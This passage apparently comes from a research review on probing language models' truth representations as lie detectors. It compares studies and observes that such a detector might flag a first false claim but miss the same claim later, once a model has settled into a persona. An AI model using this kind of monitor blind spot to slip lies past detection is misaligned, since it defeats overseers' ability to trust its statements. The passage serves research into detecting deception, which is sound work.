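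The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, after it had already played along for several messages. The activation there may reflect which answer fits the conversation more than what the model would say outside it. They also tested only a few conversations and note that asking the question may itself change the role.

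Under either explanation, a lie detector that relies on truth representations could flag the first false claim in a conversation and pass the same claim later, once the model has settled into the role. Passing the later claim could be correct if the persona's belief is the one that counts, but it is a missed lie if the default belief counts. Von Klinski and colleagues tested personas with only one question and one reply at a time, so their results don't show whether the new probe would keep tracking the default belief in a long conversation.
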